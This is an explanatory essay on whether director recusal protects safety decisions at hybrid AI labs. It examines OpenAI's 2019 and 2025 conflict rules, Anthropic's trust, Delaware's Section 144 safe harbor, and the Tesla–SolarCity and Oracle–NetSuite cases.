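# Does director recusal protect safety decisions at hybrid AI labs?

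## What does recusal mean on the board of a hybrid AI lab?

Recusal is a director's withdrawal from a decision because of a personal interest in it. Company boards and public agencies have long relied on it, and hybrid AI labs do too. These labs take investors' money but give a body with a public mission control of the company or a say in who sits on its board. OpenAI and Anthropic are the two most prominent. Their boards oversee safety decisions, including how long to test a model, how tightly to guard it, and whether to release it. These decisions can affect a great deal of money, and some directors may stand to gain from a particular outcome. The usual remedy is for those directors to recuse themselves.

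### Boards, duties and kinds of company

A board of directors sets a company's long-term plans, hires and fires its top executives, and carries final responsibility for the business. Delaware law governs both labs' companies and gives directors two main duties, which the state explains for lay readers in *The Delaware Way*. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding and to critically review what managers give them. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation and its stockholders ahead of themselves. A director breaches the duty of loyalty by steering the company into an unfair deal with a business he owns.

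Boards like recusal largely because of how courts enforce the duty of loyalty. A Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that turns out badly if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and they acted carefully and in good faith. If most of them did have a conflict, they may have to prove that the deal was entirely fair. Boards therefore have a strong legal motive to leave a decision to directors without a conflict, whether or not those directors will decide any better.

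The kind of organisation determines whose interests its directors must serve. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors serve its stated mission. Directors of a conventional company may consider workers or the public only so far as this makes money for stockholders, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's note on a recent ruling. The capped-profit company was an attempt at a compromise between the two. OpenAI (2019) limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

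A public benefit corporation (PBC) has no such cap. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Only stockholders can sue to enforce that balance, and only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

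OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a capped-profit company in 2019 and replaced that company with a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group, in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In the count given by *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the new structure, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are dual-board directors, who also sit on the company's board.

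Anthropic is a PBC without a nonprofit parent. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects four of seven directors, though one of those four seats was empty in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic filed later that month to sell shares to the public, offering only one of its five classes of common stock.

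### Three degrees of stepping aside

People use the word "recusal" for things that differ a good deal in strength.

At a minimum, a director with a conflict of interest gives up the vote. Under Robert's Rules of Order, a standard American manual for running meetings, a member who would profit from a contract abstains from voting on it. *Director Ethics, Conflicts of Interest & Recusal* cites this rule but also advises the director to leave the room. British law sets a similar minimum in the part of the Companies Act headed *A company's directors* (2008). When directors authorise a colleague's conflict of interest, the colleague's vote does not count, nor does their presence count toward the quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid meeting), but the clause does not require them to leave. Some lawyers would not call this recusal. A speaker on AHLA's *Health Care Corporate Governance Issues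 Related to Abstention and Recusal*, a health lawyers' podcast, calls it abstention and keeps "recusal" for withdrawal from the whole process.

A director can also give up both the vote and the discussion. *Private Company Directorship*, from the American directors' association NACD, describes a version in which the director may first state a point of view, then leaves until the vote is over. This lets the other directors hear things they need to know that only the recused director may know, but the director may still influence the vote by arguing for one side before leaving.

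Full recusal also covers access to papers and staff. ORIC's *Managing a conflict of interest*, guidance from the Australian regulator of Indigenous corporations, advises the director to ask for no papers on the matter, avoid informal conversations that might influence colleagues, and leave the room without being asked. Business Law Today's *10 Tips for Handling Conflicts of Interest* adds that the director should see only redacted minutes. At an AI lab, the exclusion has to cover staff because a director who can call the head of testing could get much of the same information without the board papers.

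Even a director who leaves the room for a decision returns afterward. In a committee transcript on openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament raises the case of a Ms. Verschuren, who left the room when her own companies came up but kept her position of authority. The member wonders whether her leaving removed the conflict.

### One release decision, in six stages

A board vote comes late in the decision process. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) divided this process into four steps: initiation, when someone makes a proposal; ratification, when someone approves it; implementation; and monitoring. They argued that organisations whose managers do not bear the financial results of their decisions survive partly by having some people propose and carry out decisions and others approve and monitor them.

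A model release can be divided into six stages before monitoring begins. Initiation includes setting the agenda, preparing the evidence and framing the options. Ratification includes the discussion and the vote. The sixth stage is carrying out the result. OpenAI has published enough of its procedure to trace a model through these stages, mainly in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 policy on severe risks. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still referred readers to that policy's appendix on decision-making.

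1. Someone puts the release on the agenda. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally goes through the process, and an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, rules on unclear cases. Nothing in the appendix requires a board vote on each release. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can see into the process and can choose to review a decision.
2. Staff prepare the evidence. They run tests and compile the results, with any observations they think noteworthy, into a Capabilities Report. For a model that may cross a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the risk that remains. Both go to the advisory group, whose members and chair the chief executive (or someone the chief executive designates) appoints.
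3. The advisory group frames the options. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or different terms of release. OpenAI wants its recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.
4. The decision-makers discuss it. At board level this happens only if the SSC or the full board takes the matter up.
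5. Someone decides. The chief executive or the designee makes the go/no-go decision and can do so without the advisory group. The board may reverse it, and the SSC can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025).
6. Managers carry out the result. The chief executive or the designee is responsible for resourcing any further work on safeguards, including work that the board has ordered against management's wishes.

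Ordinary recusal, in which a director gives up the vote or leaves the room, affects only the board's discussion and vote. Suppose OpenAI's full board reviewed a release and Sam Altman, who is both chief executive and a director, stepped out. The remaining directors would be reviewing a decision that he or his designee had made. They would rely on reports from staff who answer to him and advice from a panel that he or his designee had appointed, and his managers would carry out whatever the directors chose. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the chief executive already manages the decision, and he also ratifies it if the board doesn't step in. In that case, there is no board vote for him to withdraw from.

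Full recusal also limits an outside director's influence before the board decides, because someone who sees no papers and talks to no staff will struggle to shape the evidence. A chief executive can't withdraw from a major release in this way and still run the company in any useful sense.

### Conflicts that pass and conflicts that stay

A transaction conflict is confined to one deal. For example, if the lab wants to buy chips from a company that a director part-owns, the director leaves for that item and the others decide. A standing conflict affects nearly every major decision. The clearest example is a director who owns shares whose value depends on how fast the lab releases models.

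British company law has a rough parallel. FSP Law's *Directors’ Conflicts of Interest* separates the rule for a particular transaction from the rule for continuing situations, such as holding conflicting appointments. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Directors’ duties and liabilities* (2024) includes a seat on a competitor's board or a significant shareholding in a competitor among those situations. The categories overlap, since a director on a competitor's board has a continuing conflict that becomes transactional when the two companies do business.

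Recusal suits a passing conflict because the board loses only one voice on one item, and the director keeps the rest of the job. For public officials, the OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* recommend recusal where a conflict is unlikely to recur often. Where a conflict is likely to continue, they treat case-by-case recusal as inappropriate and call for the option of moving some of the official's functions to someone else. Their other remedies include selling the interest and resigning.

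The American federal rule, in eCFR's *Prohibited financial interests*, gives the example of an Air Force employee who owns $33,778 of stock in an aircraft engine manufacturer and is being considered for a post developing a new fighter. Because recusal would keep the employee out of decisions that make up much of the new job, the agency can require the employee to sell the stock, normally within 90 days.

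None of this binds company directors, but the same reasoning applies to them. A lab director who stepped aside from everything that affects the pace of releases would have few decisions left to make, and if several directors held shares, too few might remain to decide. Boards are more likely to avoid looking closely and to count fewer things as conflicts.

Under Delaware's public benefit corporation statute, owning the company's stock does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest when they balance profit against public benefit, unless it would also create one in a conventional company. This makes sense for a conventional company, because shares align directors' interests with those of the stockholders they serve. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it gave this as the reason companies often pay directors in stock. At a hybrid lab, directors must also weigh public benefit,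 but their shares give them a personal financial interest in profit.

### What a director can have at stake

Equity in the lab, whether shares or options, is the most direct stake. It creates an ongoing conflict of interest, and the remedy is to sell, which can be hard while the company is private.

Holdings in the lab's suppliers and customers are harder to classify. A director with a large position in a data-centre company could profit whenever the lab's demand for computing grows, even when the board has no contract to consider. Such holdings look like transaction conflicts because people notice them when the lab signs a contract, but recusal from that contract doesn't address the director's wider interest in the lab using more computing.

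A salary or position that depends on the lab's success is even harder to resolve, because the holder can't sell it. The federal rule treats paid employment as a financial interest, and it can cover unpaid posts too. In one of its examples, a land-management official may have to resign as the unpaid vice president of a wild-horse foundation before taking a policy job. A chief executive's pay, standing and career would still depend on the company even if they owned no shares.

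At OpenAI, the Foundation has a financial interest of its own, in addition to any held by individual directors. At the October 2025 restructuring, it held stock worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant that gives it significant additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Even a Foundation director with no personal holdings oversees a charity whose wealth depends on the company's growth. Recusal cannot resolve this conflict because every Foundation director is in the same position.

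### What would count as success

Recusal protects a safety decision if the result matches the one that fully informed people with no stake would have reached. Delaware's PBC statute has a similar but weaker test. A director satisfies the duty to stockholders and the company if a balancing decision is "informed and disinterested" and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The test sets a minimum for the director's conduct and rules out only indefensible results. A board could meet it and still release a model that better-informed outsiders would have held back.

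The person with the most to gain from a release may also know the most about the model, so sending that person out of the room removes their knowledge as well as their conflict of interest. The test also doesn't favor caution, since informed people with no stake might well release the model. A board that halted the release out of ignorance would fail the test, just as it would if it approved the release for money.

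Nobody can observe what those people would have decided, so any judgment about a real board has to rest on indirect signs, such as whether the directors who voted had seen the same test results as the recused director.

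## What has OpenAI promised about directors with a financial stake?

OpenAI has made two different promises about directors who stand to gain from its success. In March 2019, when it set up its capped-profit company, OpenAI promised that only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold financial stakes in the company at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the "limited partners" (the investors and employees with a claim on the profits) might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to limit what directors may consider when they make safety decisions. The newer promise covers more kinds of interest, but outsiders are much less likely to find out whether directors keep it.

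### The 2019 rule and its gaps

The 2019 rule limited directors with financial stakes to a minority of the board, so most directors could still vote when a conflict of interest barred that minority from voting.

The rule's literal wording covered many safety decisions. If staff wanted three more months to test a model that was ready to sell, the delay would cost investors money and might serve the mission, so directors with stakes would lose their vote. But the only example OpenAI gave was payouts to investors and employees, so a director could have argued that the rule was meant for decisions about dividing up money. He could also have argued that there was no conflict, because a dangerous release would ruin the company and investors therefore wanted a safe model as much as anyone. That is sometimes true, but a director could say it about almost any release.

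Someone therefore had to decide whether a conflict existed, and OpenAI didn't say who. If it was the chairman, then in 2019 the decision belonged to Greg Brockman, an employee. If it was the full board, directors with stakes would have helped decide whether they themselves could vote. Letting only the directors without stakes decide would have avoided both problems.

The rule also counted only stakes in OpenAI's own company. A director with shares in a supplier or customer could still vote, and so could a salaried executive with no equity. By March 2024, two directors' companies, Adam D'Angelo's Quora and board chair Bret Taylor's startup Sierra, ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. Under the 2019 wording, each man could still have voted on whether to withdraw a model that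 his own company was using.

Finally, the rule took away only the vote, which is the weakest form of stepping aside. A chief scientist with a stake could still have read the board papers, argued for release and answered his colleagues' questions before they voted. This may have been reasonable, because the employees on the board presumably knew the most about the models. But OpenAI later described a stricter arrangement for an outsider, the nonvoting observer that Microsoft, a major investor, had on the board for less than a year, until July 2024. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers told California that the observer had sat out any part of a meeting that could create a conflict. The observer had no vote, so the exclusion only makes sense if attendance itself matters.

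### Whom the rule would have affected

When OpenAI announced the rule, it named its eight directors but did not say which of them held stakes. The table shows what the rule would have meant for each director.

| Director | Role in March 2019 | Vote on a conflicted decision |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Chairman and chief technology officer | Lost if he held a stake |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Lost if he held a stake |
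| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Kept if he had no stake, as he later claimed |
| Reid Hoffman | Not an employee, but his charitable foundation had invested | Unclear |
| Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley, Shivon Zilis | Not employees | Kept unless they held a stake |

Only a minority of the eight directors could hold stakes, which means at most three. If all three employees held stakes, they reached that limit and left five directors to vote on conflicted decisions. Counting the investment by Hoffman's foundation as his own stake would then have brought the total to four, one more than the rule allowed. So either at least one employee had no stake or OpenAI did not count the foundation's investment. Leaving it out is defensible because a charity's gains don't enrich its founder, although a founder may still care how the investment turns out.

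Altman, the chief executive, held no equity, so he could vote on every decision, including those from which directors with equity had to abstain. The rule did not cover his interest in his pay, reputation or job.

The rule also depended on directors disclosing what they owned. Fortune (2024) reported in May that Helen Toner, a former director, alleged that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even as he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. If her allegation is right, the other directors could not have judged whether owning the fund counted as a stake. The general conflict policy included few ways to uncover such interests. When its tax return for 2021 asked how it monitored and enforced the policy, OpenAI answered that the secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy each year and took their questions. OpenAI did use a committee of disinterested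 directors to set top managers' pay.

The 2019 rule may no longer have been in force by late 2023. The board then had six seats, and *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) reported that none of its members could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. The 2019 rule would have let two of the six hold stakes, so OpenAI may have tightened it, or the report may be mistaken. Brockman sat on the board until November 2023, and a letter to Altman from the US House Oversight Committee (2026) cites a Reuters report that Brockman has disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion. If he held any of it while he was a director, no total ban was in force, at least in practice.

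### A stronger policy that nobody outside could read

OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days. The following March, after a law firm had reviewed the episode, OpenAI announced governance changes including new guidelines, a whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. The only item on conflicts of interest was "Strengthening OpenAI's Conflict of Interest Policy". Tong and Tiwary (2024), who covered the announcement, noted that the board gave few details. When the company's lawyers wrote to California more than a year later, they again listed the strengthened policy as an improvement, citing only OpenAI's own announcements.

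The March announcement did not mention an audit committee. The House Oversight Committee, relying on press reports, wrote in May 2026 that the new board had created one to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. It added that OpenAI had disclosed none of the details. The House committee asked for a briefing and for all of OpenAI's conflict policies since 2015.

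The new policy could be much better than the 2019 rule. It might cover holdings in other companies and have an audit committee decide whether a conflict exists, whereas the 2019 rule didn't specify who decides. But it could also have dropped the ban on interested directors voting, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell without the text.

In September 2024, Altman left the SSC, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Fortune (2024) saw Altman's removal as an apparent response to concerns about conflicts of interest. A standing conflict calls for this kind of remedy, although Altman remained a director and the chief executive.

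### What the 2025 agreements require

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a chance to bargain, because they supervise charities and either could have objected. In May 2025 the company's lawyers were still describing the future directors' duty as the ordinary three-way balance that Delaware law requires at any PBC, and they mentioned no exception for safety. By October there was a safety exception in a memorandum between the nonprofit and the California Attorney General (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely parallel commitments.

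Paragraph 8 of the California text says that on "safety and security issues" the company's board must consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule applies to members of the SSC when they act for the committee. "Any other interest" is broad enough to include a director's salary, a stake in a customer or a friendship with the chief executive, none of which the 2019 rule covered.

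The requirement also has more legal force than a website announcement because it is in the company's certificate of incorporation. It appears in Article III, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which a former OpenAI employee and three outside advocates signed. Paragraph 7 of the memorandum requires the nonprofit's written approval for changes to that article. This offers less protection than it seems to, because most of the people who would give the nonprofit's approval also sit on the company's board.

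The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues" beyond saying that they include the SSC's actions and decisions. Halting a release clearly counts. It is less clear whether the term covers the share of computing power that goes to safety testing, or a launch date promised to a large customer. If the directors treat these as ordinary business, the usual balancing applies and shareholders' returns count again. Someone therefore has to decide whether a matter is a safety issue, much as someone had to decide in 2019 whether there was a conflict. Not For Private Gain criticizes the requirement for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

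Paragraph 8 also doesn't exclude commercial arguments if directors put them in terms of OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter holds that the organisation must be at the cutting edge of AI to do this well, and the company's lawyers told California that its ability to ensure a good outcome would suffer if it could not compete with better-funded rivals. On this view, revenue serves the mission, so a director can favour a quick release for the mission's sake. Directors may sincerely believe this, and they may be right.

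The nonprofit's own wealth raises the same problem. The nonprofit is a stockholder, so directors may not weigh the value of its shares as an end in itself, even though it will spend the money on charitable work. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the nonprofit's warrant, which rewards a steep rise in the share price, gives it a reason to favour speed and could bias the SSC's decisions about releases.

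Under paragraph 9 of the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, consistent with practice before the restructuring. To know how far this right extends, an outsider would need the contract, a written consent of September 2024 that sets out the committee's powers, and some knowledge of the earlier practice. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum does not require it to publish either document. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the consent.

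Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It isn't obvious how this power fits with the committee's approval right. A committee that can't reach a decision would block a release if its approval is required, but not if it only has the power to halt one. This difference would matter most if recusals left too few members to act.

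Paragraph 10 keeps the committee's chair off the company's board. He can attend all its meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. Staying off the board spares him a company director's duty to shareholders. It also protects him from being voted out by shareholders, who could remove a company director for blocking a profitable release. Not For Private Gain found that the certificate lets shareholders remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

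The other committee members have no such protection. After OpenAI reconstituted the committee in September 2024, its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Under the structure OpenAI announced in October 2025, every Foundation director at the time except Kolter also joined the company's board. The memorandum also does not bar any committee member, including the chair, from owning OpenAI stock.

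Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. The California text requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair (NFP is the nonprofit). Delaware's summary requires only two directors who don't serve on the company's board, so a new director would clearly qualify. Under the California text, a new director would qualify only if "current" means at the deadline rather than at the signing.

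Paragraph 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers and must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides which directors qualify. A director who votes on a colleague's independence may later need that colleague's vote, and a strict reading of the standard could leave the board without the required majority of independent directors. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI already counts as independent some directors who have ties to it through other entities, and warns that the board may read the standard too narrowly. OpenAI lists D'Angelo and Taylor as independent.

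In paragraph 16, OpenAI promises "robust" governance guidelines and conflict of interest policies. It doesn't say what the policies must contain, whether the public may see them, or when a director must step aside. Paragraph 7 requires the nonprofit's approval for changes to the company's governance guidelines but does not mention the conflict policies. More usefully, paragraph 16 reserves the company's audit, pay and nominating committees for independent directors, which keeps Altman off all three.

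Under paragraph 21, dual-board directors must take yearly training on their duties to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, so a company officer helps teach directors when to put other interests ahead of the company's. The stated aim is to ensure that directors' duties are to the mission and not to "private or other interests". That aim fits their work on the nonprofit's board and, for safety decisions, on the company's board. On the company's other decisions, Delaware law requires them to give shareholders' interests some weight. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors could keep track of which duty applies when.

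### From who may vote to what voters may consider

Suppose a director owns a large block of OpenAI shares and the board is about to vote on delaying a model. The 2019 rule allowed her to argue against the delay but not to vote on it. The 2025 agreements allow her to do both, provided she ignores her shares.

The 2019 rule would work even if the director didn't know that her shares were affecting her judgment, because it took away her vote. Paragraph 8 relies on her to disregard the shares, which is hard if she knows she is biased and harder if she doesn't.

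Still, the newer rule has advantages. It applies to every director, including a chief executive with no equity, and it lets the people who understand the models best keep their votes. It also gives a legal defence to a director who wants to halt a release. Without the rule, a PBC director who delayed a valuable product would have to show some regard for shareholders' returns, but under it she can tell angry shareholders that the certificate forbade her to consider their money. This defence may turn out to be the rule's main effect, since a director who wants to approve a release for the money only needs to give a better reason.

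OpenAI could have both kept interested directors from voting and told the remaining directors to consider only the mission.

### Could anyone detect a breach?

An investigator could check compliance with the 2019 rule in most cases by comparing a list of directors' holdings with the minutes showing who voted. Outsiders had neither, and even basic facts about directors' finances could take years to come out. According to the House Oversight Committee, it emerged only in litigation in 2026 that Brockman held stakes in two startups that Altman had backed, as well as a share of Altman's family fund. But a court with those records could at least have determined whether someone had broken the rule.

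Compliance with paragraph 8 depends on a director's reasons, and directors control the record of their reasons. A director who wants the share price to rise is unlikely to say so in a meeting and will talk about the mission instead, perhaps sincerely. Two directors could cast the same vote and give the same explanation even though only one of them complies.

Some breaches would leave traces. A director might write an email urging a release before a funding round. The committee's papers might include a sales forecast, which would at least show that members had received information they weren't supposed to use. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require the SSC to record its reasoning on important decisions in writing when it makes them. This would stop directors from inventing reasons after something had gone wrong, and outsiders could compare the stated reasons with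 the test results. But lawyers could still draft the record in the wording the certificate requires, even if the directors had other reasons.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now serves on the SSC, argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This standard avoids guessing at motives and is probably the better way to judge whether a lab is safe, but it is a poor test of paragraph 8. A harmful release might be an honest mistake, and directors might approve a harmless one purely for the money. A long run of decisions would reveal more, especially if the committee kept approving releases on the commercial timetable when the safety evidence was weak.

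The attorneys general have better ways to check on OpenAI than the public does. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, and its senior people must be available to meet with the California Attorney General's office every quarter. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year, but the memorandum does not require this of the Safety and Security Committee. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and a lawsuit could bring out emails and sworn testimony. But the California Attorney General would first need some reason to suspect a breach, and the memorandum is based on information that OpenAI supplied and vouched for.

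### Is the 2019 rule still alive?

None of the public documents described here shows that OpenAI's rule on directors' financial stakes still applies. The rule concerned stakes in OpenAI LP, the capped-profit partnership, and that structure no longer exists. OpenAI's page on its current structure names the directors and explains the shareholdings, but gives no limit on how many directors may own shares and no rule about when they may vote. The California memorandum and Delaware's summary contain neither. Under its own terms, the memorandum is the parties' entire agreement on its subject, so California could not use it to enforce the older promise.

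OpenAI may have been paying less attention to the voting rule even before the restructuring. In a May 2025 letter, its lawyers listed safeguards from 2019, including the shared mission, the nonprofit's control, the caps on returns and the warnings to investors, but left out the voting rule. The omission is weak evidence, since the list wasn't meant to be complete. But the lawyers were defending OpenAI against the charge that private interests had captured a charity, and a ban on interested directors' votes would have helped their case.

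The rule could still be in OpenAI's unpublished conflict policy. If OpenAI has dropped the rule, it can point to the announcement that introduced it, where it reserved the right to update the arrangements "as the world changes". A stock market listing may settle part of the question, because a public prospectus would normally list directors' shareholdings and their dealings with the company. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had filed its listing paperwork confidentially, and no public version appears to have followed by early December.

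## What does the law ask of a director who steps aside?

Delaware law seldom requires a director to step aside, but once directors with no stake have approved a deal that benefits a colleague, the deal is much harder to challenge in court. But judges and legislators developed these rules for deals in which a company might pay an insider too much, and a decision to release a model usually involves no such deal.

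When a recusal meets the law's requirements, courts defer to the board under the business judgment rule, as described earlier. Under the alternative standard, "entire fairness", the people defending a deal must prove that a fair process led to a fair price. Lawyers fight hard over which standard applies because the choice often decides the case.

### Section 144 before and after 2025

Section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law covers deals in which a director or officer has a personal interest. Haynes Boone's *Delaware's Corporate Law Reform* explains that the version in force until 2025 barred courts from canceling a deal solely because of a director's interest if disinterested directors or stockholders had approved it, or if it was fair. It did not protect the director from liability. Judges worked out the rules on liability case by case, according to Goodwin's *Delaware Creates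 More Corporate Clarity and Overhauls Rules Governing Conflicted Transactions* (2025).

In March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21, which turned section 144 into a safe harbor, a set of steps that protects anyone who follows them. Weil's *Delaware Enacts Conflict Transaction Safe Harbors and Curbs Stockholder Inspection Rights* (2025) sets out the steps for a director's or officer's conflict. The members of the board or a board committee must know the material facts about the person's interest, including any part they played in starting, negotiating or approving the deal. A majority of the disinterested directors then serving on that body must approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest, the decision must go to a committee of at least two disinterested directors. A vote of disinterested stockholders can also protect a deal, according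 to the official summary of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025).

A deal that meets these conditions is safe from both damages and court orders to undo it. None of the conditions requires the interested director to leave or keep quiet. The disclosure rule allows for the possibility that he negotiated the deal himself. He could argue for it at length and still be protected if his colleagues knew of his interest and enough of the disinterested ones voted yes. The statute therefore requires less than the minimum degree of stepping aside described earlier, since the deal only needs enough votes without his.

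Much therefore depends on who counts as disinterested. The statutory definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Delaware Amends DGCL Section 144 to Add Safe Harbors*, excludes anyone with a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who has one. Directors of listed companies who meet the stock exchange's independence test get a strong presumption that they are disinterested. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) points out that this holds even if the interested person put them on the board. The presumption would help directors of OpenAI or Anthropic only once the company's shares trade on an exchange.

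The amendments also cover deals made before the law passed, except where a lawsuit was already pending on February 17, 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). Stockholders challenged the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, arguing that the legislature had taken away the power of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to do justice in such cases and had wiped out claims that people already held. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, as Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports. The decision was unanimous, according to Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026).

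The safe harbor is probably not the only way to defend a deal. H2O's law-school casebook page *DGCL § 144* (2026) notes that the section doesn't state that it is exclusive. A board that misses one of the steps can presumably still defend the deal under the older case law, which sets stricter requirements for the person with the conflict.

### Total abstention

The strictest idea in that case law comes from *Weinberger v. UOP*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1983. Signal owned just over half of UOP and bought the rest for $21 a share. Two men who sat on both boards had used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal. The study, which UOP's outside directors never saw, concluded that any price up to $24 would be a good investment.

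The court held that a director of two companies owes full loyalty to each. It recognized that the companies could handle the conflict by setting up an independent body to negotiate, or that the directors with divided loyalties could recuse themselves fully through "total abstention from any participation in the matter".

Total abstention is practical when one or two directors have divided loyalties, but OpenAI has nine directors who sit on both boards. If all nine abstained on the Foundation's side when it negotiated a contract with the company, such as the one that gives the SSC its approval right, only two people would be left to negotiate for the Foundation.

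### Musk and SolarCity: out of the vote, in the conversation

In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar-panel installer that was running short of cash. Elon Musk was Tesla's chief executive and chaired both companies' boards. He owned about 22% of each company, and two of his cousins had founded SolarCity. His shares alone gave him little reason to care about the price, because if Tesla overpaid, his gain as a SolarCity stockholder would roughly offset his loss as a Tesla stockholder. He had more reason to care whether the deal happened, because his rocket company, SpaceX, had bought $255 million of SolarCity's bonds, and SolarCity's collapse would have hurt him and his family.

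Tesla's board put the idea off in February and again in March. When it decided in June to make an offer, it barred Musk from voting, along with Antonio Gracias, who also sat on both boards. Both could still join high-level discussions of strategy, because the board wanted their knowledge of the solar business. The board never discussed whether Musk's brother Kimbal, another director, should step aside, and he voted.

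The limits on Musk's role were loose. At the June meeting, Tesla's bankers at Evercore recommended offering $25 to $27 a share. Musk seems to have proposed about $28.50. After he left the room, the board approved an opening offer of $26.50 to $28.50, with his figure at the top. He also told his cousin Lyndon Rive, SolarCity's chief executive, that Tesla would lend SolarCity money, but Tesla's board then refused. In July he arranged daily calls with Evercore to speed up its review of SolarCity's finances. Robyn Denholm, the director who led the negotiations, joined many of the calls with the wider team but did not know that he was also speaking to the bankers privately. When Evercore decided to recommend a lower offer, it told Musk a day before it told the board.

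Stockholders sued, and every director except Musk settled before trial. Slights (2022), the trial judge in *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, assumed without deciding that Musk controlled Tesla and that the board as a whole had a conflict. He applied entire fairness, the hardest test for Musk to pass. He found that Musk was "more involved in the process than a conflicted fiduciary should be" and that the board's rules for his recusal were imprecise and loosely enforced.

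Musk won anyway, mainly because the price was fair. Evercore's review had found that SolarCity was close to breaching the terms of its debt, so the board cut its offer below the original range. Slights concluded that SolarCity was worth at least what Tesla paid. He also gave weight to Denholm, whom he found an extraordinarily credible witness and whose independence nobody seriously questioned. *Entire Fairness Can be Satisfied Without Use of a Special Committee* (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2023) reports that the plaintiffs had wanted more than $13 billion and that the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result in June 2023.

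### Ellison and NetSuite: out of the room, under written rules

Oracle's purchase of NetSuite, also in 2016, began with a similar conflict. Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder and a director, owned 28.4% of Oracle and 39.8% of NetSuite. For every extra dollar Oracle paid, he stood to lose about 28 cents through his Oracle shares and gain about 40 cents through his NetSuite shares, so unlike Musk, he would clearly profit if his company overpaid.

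Ellison had talked for years about combining Oracle and NetSuite. Shortly before a board retreat in January 2016, he told Safra Catz, one of Oracle's two chief executives, that it was time to do it. The retreat was held on his estate, and he left before the board discussed NetSuite. In March the board, without him, gave a special committee of three directors the power to negotiate the purchase, look for alternatives or reject the idea. The committee hired its own lawyers and bankers and met fifteen times.

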